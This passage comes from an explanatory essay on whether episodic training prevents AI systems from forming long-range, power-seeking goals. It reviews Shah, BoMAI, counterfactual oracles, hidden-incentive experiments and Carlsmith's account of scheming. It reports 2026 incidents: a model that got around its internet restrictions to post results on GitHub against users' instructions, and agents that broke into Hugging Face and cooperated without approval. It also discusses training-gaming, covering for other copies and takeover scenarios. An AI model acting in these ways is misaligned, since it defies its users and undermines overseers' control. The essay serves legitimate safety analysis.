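3. A system that gives up reward now to prepare for later episodes therefore scores worse than one that doesn't, and training tends to remove it.
4. The system that remains should pursue results within its current episode, if it pursues goals at all, and should go on doing so after training.
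5. Lasting power is useful only to a system whose goals extend far enough for the power to pay off.
6. Developers should therefore not expect ordinary training to produce systems that seek lasting power.

Premise 3 applies only to systems that sacrifice reward, so this selection does not remove a system that has a long-range goal but earns full reward in every training episode. Premise 4 is the most disputed because it draws a conclusion about the trained system's goals from what training rewards. Shah's commenter doubted this step.

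Shah himself raised the difficulty for premise 1 that some jobs, such as chief executive, would need very long episodes. The standard method would be to reward a system for doing the job well and let it try many approaches. If each attempt took five years and training needed 10,000 attempts, companies would have to supply 50,000 years of experience. Developers might instead train the system on parts of the job and hope that it generalised to the whole. Shah thought this view was reasonable but did not expect the approach to work. He concluded that a chief-executive AI would probably need something other than standard deep reinforcement learning, and that the result might not be goal-directed.

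This argument has weakened as AI has improved. The long tasks that agents carried out by 2026 suggest that systems can generalise over longer periods better than Shah expected, though a few days of work is still far from five years of running a company. But if developers achieve long-range competence by some other method, the episodic-training objection doesn't automatically apply to the resulting systems.

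Shah also warned that even a short horizon may be too long. He imagined a person who decides each morning what an agent should do, and an agent that plans only for that day. Such an agent could be extremely useful without having a long-term goal, but he thought that very powerful optimisation over a single day was probably unsafe. In the earlier example, gaining control was worthwhile in an episode of only eight steps, and an agent that takes one step a second has 86,400 steps in a day. The objection gives reason to doubt that the agent would build up power for next year, but no reason to doubt that it would seize control early in the day to do better by the evening.

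He ended the post by accepting that there were still good reasons to expect people to build goal-directed AI by default, and recommended looking for other ways to get the same abilities. In an interview that August, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. The summary lists three main reasons: developers would correct problems as AI gradually improved, more capable systems would probably be easier to understand, and future AI would probably not divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that serves it. None of these is about episodes, so he does not seem to have given the episodic argument much weight in his estimate.

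### A sealed room

In the same year, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, described a design for which they could prove something like the objection's conclusion. They called it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is a reinforcement learner on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and each episode works as follows:

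1. The operator closes the room's only door, and no information can get out while it stays closed.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a limited amount of text on a screen. The operator types a limited amount of text in reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI has by then received all its reward for that episode.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the reward it has received. Gaining power outside therefore wouldn't increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even if BoMAI knew everything and could see how to take over.

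A time limit alone may not be enough, because a more capable system may gain control faster. The room solves this problem. While the door is shut, BoMAI can't gain control outside before the episode ends, however capable it is, as long as the room really is sealed. The episode can then last as long as the operator can bear to stay inside. That would be long enough to propose a research plan, but not to learn a chief executive's job from complete attempts at it.

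The operator is there to reward work that only a person can judge, such as whether an argument is good or a line of research is promising, and not as a safety measure. For simple tasks, a program could give the rewards. BoMAI has no incentive to seek power over the outside world, but it could still gain reward by persuading the operator that bad work is good. The lack of that incentive also offers no protection if the operator leaves the room with a harmful idea.

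A system like this would be of little value if it learned nothing, so the paper also proves that BoMAI becomes capable. It starts with a vast collection of possible models of the world, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. At the start of an episode it picks the most probable model and plans to maximise the episode's reward according to that model. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is

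P(mentor chooses) = min(1, η × expected information gain)

Here η is a fixed constant, and the information gain is how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and the mentor from watching. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of the squares of these probabilities over all episodes has a finite expected value. For example, the probability could be 1/i in episode i, in which case the mentor would take over about ten of the first 10,000 episodes.

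They then prove that, in the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. They expect it to be much higher, because people learn only a small part of what they could from their observations. Given enough data about cancer, for instance, BoMAI might propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was bad at studying the disease. As in Christiano's example of an agent that helps with basic science, a system with a limited reward horizon can still work on long-term subjects.

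The proof assumes that BoMAI's collection includes a correct model of the real world and a correct model of the mentor. Including every computable model would ensure this, but BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no computer could do. Cohen and colleagues offer BoMAI as a precise object to study, and hope that developers can later build its safety features into practical systems.

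The safety argument also has a gap because BoMAI plans using a model of the world. That model could fit everything BoMAI has seen so far and still wrongly imply that its reward depends on events after the door opens, which would give BoMAI a reason to care about those events. To address this, BoMAI gives less weight to models that need more memory, and the proof assumes, roughly, that a model with this mistake needs more memory than an accurate one. The proof shows that BoMAI is probably unambitious after enough episodes, but it doesn't guarantee that the early episodes are safe.

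The result supports only part of the episodic-training objection. The proof shows that a system in this room whose goal is to maximise reward within its episode has no use for outside power, which supports premise 5. But BoMAI has this goal because its designers define it that way, so the proof gives no evidence for premise 4, that training a neural network in episodes would produce such a goal.

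### The oracle as ordinary supervised learning

Wei Dai connected the counterfactual oracle to this line of thought in September 2019, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He described Armstrong's design as a machine-learning system whose developers train it on labelled examples, never stop training it, and choose the training episodes at random after it has answered. He quoted Christiano's explanation of random selection and wrote that Christiano's counterfactual oversight applied the same idea to imitating people.

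The person or program that produces a label may look at the question but must not be influenced by the oracle's answer. Wei Dai remarked that people usually take this independence for granted in supervised learning. When developers train a system on photographs that people labelled last year, its guesses can't change those labels. Armstrong had to design a random erasure to get the same independence for an oracle that people are already using.

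The translation made the oracle look much less exotic. It also showed that ordinary training provides this protection only until people act on the system's predictions and developers retrain it on the results. Continued training lets the oracle adapt as the world changes, but Wei Dai warned that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, and perhaps harmfully, while adapting.

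He also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke had gone too far in calling their designs safe. An oracle might come to believe that it was in a simulation whose operator would at some point change its training signal to get the answer they wanted. An oracle that could not predict a person exactly might instead predict something like a person with inhuman values. And the episodic-training objection depends on training producing a system that tries to minimise its error in the current episode alone, which he thought training might not do.

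Comments on the post clarified premise 2, which concerns the training algorithm. Christiano wrote that most algorithms in use were known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode. But scoring episodes separately is not enough to guarantee this. Ofer described an algorithm that completely scrambles a network after each failed episode and leaves it unchanged after each success. Although each update depends on only one episode, a network that arranges its own success in future episodes is more likely to survive, so a long enough run would favour such networks. Christiano answered that he would not call this algorithm episodic, because it optimises total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. Ofer agreed that the example did not apply to gradient descent, but thought that evolutionary methods might have the same flaw.

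### What the record shows about influence

The links between the three proposals and the objection differ in strength:

| Proposal | What it shares with the objection | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | A capable agent can act without a long-range goal of its own | Shah acknowledged it |
| Counterfactual oracle | Effects that arrive after the episode earn no reward | Wei Dai showed a close technical match, but after Shah had made his claim |
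| Tool AI | Advanced AI may not have to be a goal-seeking agent | None on record, and Shah kept his argument separate |

In the comments below Shah's January 2019 post, Wei Dai wrote that it reminded him of approval-directed agents, and Shah replied that the idea had been "a big influence" on the views that led him to write the post. His reply is good evidence that the idea influenced the post as a whole, which is mostly about whether AI must be goal-directed, but it does not specifically address the sentence about episodes. Taylor's remark that her model was essentially Christiano's is better evidence of where the episodic assumption came from, though Shah's post does not mention her model.

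No comparable testimony exists for the counterfactual oracle. Wei Dai published his comparison eight months after Shah's post, so the comparison can't have inspired the claim. Christiano's note describes nearly the same random selection but doesn't mention Armstrong's design, and Wei Dai thought this omission was why readers had missed the connection. Work on an older kind of oracle did have a documented influence on the sealed room, as Cohen and colleagues credit some of their insights to the 2012 paper on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.

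Karnofsky had asked in 2011 whether advanced AI would have to be an agent. Shah's question about goals sounds similar, but Shah wrote that he did not regard his argument as part of the dispute over tools and agents, because an AI can act in the world without being goal-directed, as a system that imitates a person might. Wei Dai objected that a system imitating a goal-directed person in new situations would seem to need the same kind of planning. Shah answered that such a system would be goal-directed only to the extent that people are, and that an assistant whose goal changes whenever its user's goal changes is not really committed to any goal. Karnofsky's tool differs from both systems because it doesn't act. It also has no limit on its horizon, so the episodic-training objection could not have taken that idea from it.

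## Whether episodic training limits what a system wants, 2019–2026

The most disputed step in the episodic-training objection is the inference that a system whose reward stops at the end of an episode will have no goals beyond it. The commenter who questioned Shah about this in January 2019 called it speculative. Training searches through a vast number of possible networks and keeps those that earn reward. A network may learn that some result leads to reward without learning to stop pursuing that result when the episode ends.

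Shah replied that nobody had shown that deep reinforcement learning would give a network an internal goal, and that training would in any case select against giving up current reward to prepare for later episodes.

Both could be right, because training penalises a long-range goal only when the system gives up current reward to pursue it. Suppose a system with such a goal gives up a tenth of its reward whenever it sees a chance to gain something later. If every episode offers a chance, the system averages 0.9 while one that pursues only current reward averages 1, and training will strongly favour the second. If only one episode in 10,000 offers a chance, the difference is 0.00001. If the program resets the environment after each episode, there may be no difference. Shah's reply is therefore strongest where episodes affect one another, but developers often keep episodes separate.

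### Two ways to get a long-range goal

The question came up again in September 2019, in the discussion below Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. After an episode, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would have affected the score, then adjusts the parameters to improve it. Wei Dai reasoned that some parameters probably control how far ahead a system plans. If planning past the end of the episode lowers the score, each update will shorten the planning horizon a little, until the system cares only about the current episode.

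Hubinger was less optimistic, and thought that a system in the real world, where one episode runs into the next, would naturally go on valuing rewards past the end of an episode, at a discount. Ordinary reinforcement learning discounts rewards at each step within an episode and ignores rewards that come after it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its value if the episode lasts that long, and none if it ends one step earlier. A system can discount each step by 1% without knowing where the episode ends, but it has to know this to value rewards exactly as its training does.

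Wei Dai replied that an oracle that gives one answer per episode has no such habit to extend, and asked why developers of other systems couldn't set the discount factor γ to 0. They could, but a system trained that way learns nothing from delayed results, so it would need something like the per-step approval used in MONA to learn any task that takes several steps.

Hubinger also distinguished two failures. In the first, a training method rewards a system for success in later episodes, even if its developers think it doesn't. In the second, the method gives no such reward but still produces a system that cares about later episodes, perhaps because such systems are simpler or easier for training to find. Developers can correct the first failure by changing the method. To correct the second, they would have to influence which of several equally rewarded goals the system learns, since the method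 already rewards the right thing.

Ofer's algorithm, which scrambles a network only when the network fails an episode, has the first failure. Suppose an ordinary network succeeds in 90% of episodes, so it lasts 10 episodes on average. A network that also arranges easy episodes for itself succeeds in 99.9% and lasts 1,000. Even if scrambling produces 50 ordinary networks for each one that arranges easy episodes, the ordinary networks will run for 500 episodes for every 1,000 that the other kind runs.

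Wei Dai had to simulate this algorithm in his head before he saw the problem, and he asked for a quicker way to recognise such cases. Christiano knew of no mechanical test. He suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a system if that system's actions lead to high rewards in future episodes. The answer is clearly yes for Ofer's algorithm. Christiano saw no obvious way this could happen in normal reinforcement learning, but said only a proof would settle it.

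### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested several training methods for the first failure. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would benefit from some behaviour but would not learn it, however long it trained. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

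| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward by 0.5 immediately and lowers it by 1 on the next step. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, which makes each step a separate episode, so an agent passes the test by learning to defect. Cooperation is the warning sign, because a cooperating agent gives up reward now to get more in a later episode.

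Agents trained by a standard gradient method almost always passed. Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns 0.5 more than cooperating, and the method compares only these immediate rewards. This supports the answer Shah and Wei Dai had given.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations with frequent replacements, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were the same. Cooperative learners do better over several steps, so they are more likely to be copied.

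That can't be the whole explanation, because agents cooperated even when the program replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting, scores 0.5 and gets copied. On the next step, its earlier defection lowers its score to −0.5, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking. A learner's reward thus depends partly on its behavior on the previous step, so selection can favor learners that cooperated earlier.

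A simpler method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any population, but only from a contrived start. The researchers gave the agent a false memory of scoring −0.5 for defecting and treated its first step as if it had just cooperated. With that start, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without it, every agent learned to defect. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so its average for cooperating stays close to 0. When it defects twice in a row, the second defection scores −0.5 and pulls down the average for defecting. Both averages hovered around −0.07, so the agent never clearly learned that defecting scores higher.

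In a supervised version of the test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average 0. If it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random on the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Systems trained with plain gradient descent again passed, while those trained with population-based training often guessed above 0.5.

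The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if it gave up reward now, another learner would get the later benefit. This nearly eliminated the failures in most settings, though agents in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when replacement followed every step. It did not help in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Only learners that were more than 60% accurate caused this extra change, so a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail.

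These experiments provide little evidence about Hubinger's second failure, because the agent trained by the gradient method is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It can't represent a goal, let alone one that outlasts its episode. The results support the claim that plain gradient training gives no credit for later benefits, and they show that developers can undo this by adding a common technique, without changing the reward.

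### The span that training pressures

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew on these results to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the system to care about results. What the action causes after this period does not affect updates to the network. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter.

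The episode developers have in mind can differ from the period over which training rewards results, in ways that are easy to miss. A developer might think of each token a language model writes (a word or part of a word) as an episode, although normal training also rewards the model for work at one token that helps it predict later ones. Selection among finished systems can have a similar effect. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to prepare for the last would have an advantage. Carlsmith thought that such selection might be much weaker than gradient descent, and that developers should examine each training process closely and test it.

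Even if developers know exactly how long the incentivised episode is, the system's goal may extend beyond it. Suppose they train a system to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, and which one the system learns depends on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. The unlimited goal might even earn more reward, if its simplicity leaves more of the network free for finding coins. It might also survive while earning slightly less, because training doesn't remove every inefficiency.

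Carlsmith compared episodic training with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now. Some people care about that future anyway. The comparison shows that a process can produce a long-range goal it never rewarded, but not how often this would happen in machines.

Shah's reply does apply to a system that spends its ninth minute digging a mine that will open in an hour, because the system collects fewer coins and training discourages the digging. But a capable system might understand that training changes systems that score badly. It could then collect coins for the full ten minutes to keep its unlimited goal intact, and dig once training is over. Carlsmith calls seeking reward for such reasons training-gaming, and a system that does it to gain power later a schemer. A schemer sacrifices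 no reward, so training cannot remove it for doing so. This is the most serious gap in the objection, though the system must acquire both the goal and a good understanding of its training before gradient descent changes the goal.

The basic argument also holds for longer episodes. Carlsmith pointed out that training with month-long episodes doesn't reward concern for distant galaxies any more than training with five-minute episodes does. He still guessed that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a system trained on them gets used to thinking about long-term results and better at predicting them, and a long-range goal could draw on both abilities. He admitted that part of this intuition was hazy. Month-long episodes also matter because even a system that wants only reward within the month has reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so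 would increase its reward before the month ends.

Developers might also create long-range goals on purpose. If they want a system to maximise a company's profit over the next year, they could reward actions that look likely to raise profit later, as Christiano proposed for basic science, and hope that the system comes to want the profit itself. The system might instead learn only to impress its assessors. But if the plan works, training on short episodes will have produced a goal that extends far beyond them. Because the assessors are guessing about results they can't yet see, they may not notice that the system wants profit even if this seriously harms other people.

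### Shah's restatement and a rough estimate

In June 2026, Shah restated the objection on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, but spoke for himself. He did not expect developers to do reinforcement learning on year-long runs, and suggested "a week or a month at most". He therefore thought that if inaccurate feedback teaches a system to deceive people, the default prediction should be that it will seek the highest score it can get within that period. He thought a system would need much longer-range goals to have reason to take over the world.

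Shah accepted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and said that no argument rules this out. His position is therefore hard to refute with an example like the gold coins, which shows only that a longer goal is possible. But the one-month limit he describes is much less restrictive than the short episodes Taylor had in mind in 2016, because a machine taking one action per second would take about 2.6 million steps in a month.

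His prediction also assumes that the system will aim at reward, or at something very close to it. Ngo has argued that reward is a hard goal to learn because a system doesn't receive it as an input during an episode. He compared this with people, who find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. Christiano disagreed, because reward is central to training and developers may even train a system to predict it. If Ngo is right, a system may instead learn a goal such as "gold coins", which has no built-in end date. The fact that reward stops when the episode ends would then give less reason to expect the system's goal to stop there too.

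For near-future systems that do pursue reward for its own sake, a post on the forum LessWrong in 2026 gave tentative probabilities:

| What the system seeks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, while protecting this goal from training | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode, without protecting the goal | 20% |

The post favours the first type partly because it predicts that training episodes will interact more in future. For example, developers can train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating in its main task. A model that cares only about the current episode will confess to earn the reward. A model that wants reward for all its copies has reason to keep quiet, because confessing could lead developers to block the trick, so it scores worse on the confession. The post also predicts that near-future models will be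 bad at protecting their goals, and that their idea of what counts as "self" will be easy to change.

The reasons to expect a model to seek reward beyond its own episode are nearly as strong. Before reinforcement learning, a model reads a great deal of text that refers to an AI system by one name, as if all its running copies were a single individual. When it starts to seek reward, it may therefore seek reward for all of them. Current training mostly keeps episodes apart, so little would correct this. Developers who keep rejecting visibly bad models may also end up selecting one that hides its goal, because it is more likely to pass safety tests. Finally, seeking reward for one episode is so similar to seeking it for all copies that a model could drift from one to the other after release.

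These probabilities are subjective estimates, and they leave out systems that pursue something other than reward. For systems that do pursue reward, they support Shah's choice of default, but only narrowly, since the two types with longer horizons add up to 45%. They also suggest that isolated episodes, which look safest, give training the least opportunity to remove a goal that extends beyond the episode.

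### What the models of 2026 seem to want

Some of the evidence fits the objection well. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that several leading models reason during training about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes an experiment with models trained on tasks where they could cheat. The results were consistent with the models having learned to seek apparent success, but also with their having learned habits that carried over only to similar tasks, and neither explanation requires a long-range goal.

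A model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) judges that current models probably want approval for its own sake, but accepts that its measurements can't distinguish the two motives. Its method changes what a model believes its graders prefer, then checks whether the model's behaviour follows. The paper proposes also changing whether the model believes its graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep trying to please graders it believes are powerless, while one that wants approval as a means should lose interest. Until someone runs such a test successfully, a model's eagerness to please its grader is weak evidence about whether its goals extend beyond the episode.

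Models that work for long periods provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that kept trying when earlier ones would have given up. Its users asked it to improve a public benchmark and to post the results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results on GitHub. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews whole runs, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable.

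This model was persistent, but everything OpenAI describes it doing served the task it had been given. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. Part of the problem was therefore that the models forgot instructions, which has nothing to do with long-range goals.

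The evaluator METR also found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored. Taken alone, this looks like the behaviour Shah predicted. But one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, reported in her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that some agents risked failing their own task to help the others, and that their joint projects continued after individual agents had finished. A system that wants only its own reward in its current episode would have no reason to take that risk.

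Shared rewards in earlier training might explain it. OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together, and it attributed some unapproved collaboration during training to this practice. It hasn't said how it divided the reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their task, and one can give up its chance to raise the others' chances to 30%. The expected number of solutions rises from 1 to 1.2. Training favours the sacrifice if all five receive the total as their reward, but discourages it if each receives only its own score.

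Agents that had learned to cooperate under a shared reward might keep cooperating in a test that scored them separately. If so, the sacrifices would still show that a system can learn to pursue something other than the reward in its current episode, a possibility Shah's commenter had raised in 2019, but they would not show that the agents had a long-range goal.

### Harm within a single episode

A system can do serious damage without wanting anything beyond its episode. Discussions of extreme risk have often focused on agents that pursue one goal in every situation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the Hugging Face break-in shows situation-dependent goals, such as strong reward-seeking, can be dangerous too. The break-in is good evidence for this, since the agents' apparent aim concerned only a test score.

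The extent of such harm depends partly on how long the system believes its episode is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be part of one conversation or the combined work of many agents. If the reward arrives after a single short task, the system probably has no time to take over anything important. If the system regards its whole period of use as one episode, seizing control may be the best way to get a high reward, as it was in the earlier example when the episode lasted at least eight steps. After training, there may be no reward to mark the end of an episode, so developers can't be sure which view the system will take.

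A short horizon still has advantages. Redwood Research points out that developers can test for it by honestly offering a system control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A system that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if the developers then never release it, whereas a schemer would behave well and wait. The test works only if the system believes the offer. Short-sighted copies of a system also make better monitors of one another, because a monitor that wants only its own reward gains nothing by covering for another copy. This advantage disappears once the copies can misbehave in ways that developers wouldn't recognise, since reporting the misbehaviour may then earn no reward.

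Developers could also lose these advantages if they notice reward-seeking and train against the signs of it, because the system may learn to hide the reward-seeking or come to care above all about being kept in use. Redwood Research adds that a system may have a mixture of goals, most of them short-range. If it reflects on them during long use, the few long-range goals could come to dominate, because a goal that ends with the episode gives the system little reason to preserve it.

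Cotra is more worried about what groups of agents could do. She thought that one more jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could motivate agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months of her August 2026 account, and thought such a group could plausibly take control of the company eventually. This goes well beyond what the agents at Hugging Face did, and would require agents to cooperate for much longer than a single episode. Shah's argument gives some reason to doubt that separately rewarded agents would do so, but the sacrifices Cotra reported weaken that reason.

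Christiano thought that a single reward-seeking system would seize power if it got the chance, under almost any reasonable interpretation of "reward". Ngo disagreed and offered some exceptions. A system might, for example, rewrite its training so that only one step counts, collect a perfect reward for that step and stop. Another might want a high reward only for itself and only in the current episode. It could still seek power, but it would never make copies of itself and would eventually stop functioning, though perhaps only after harming people.
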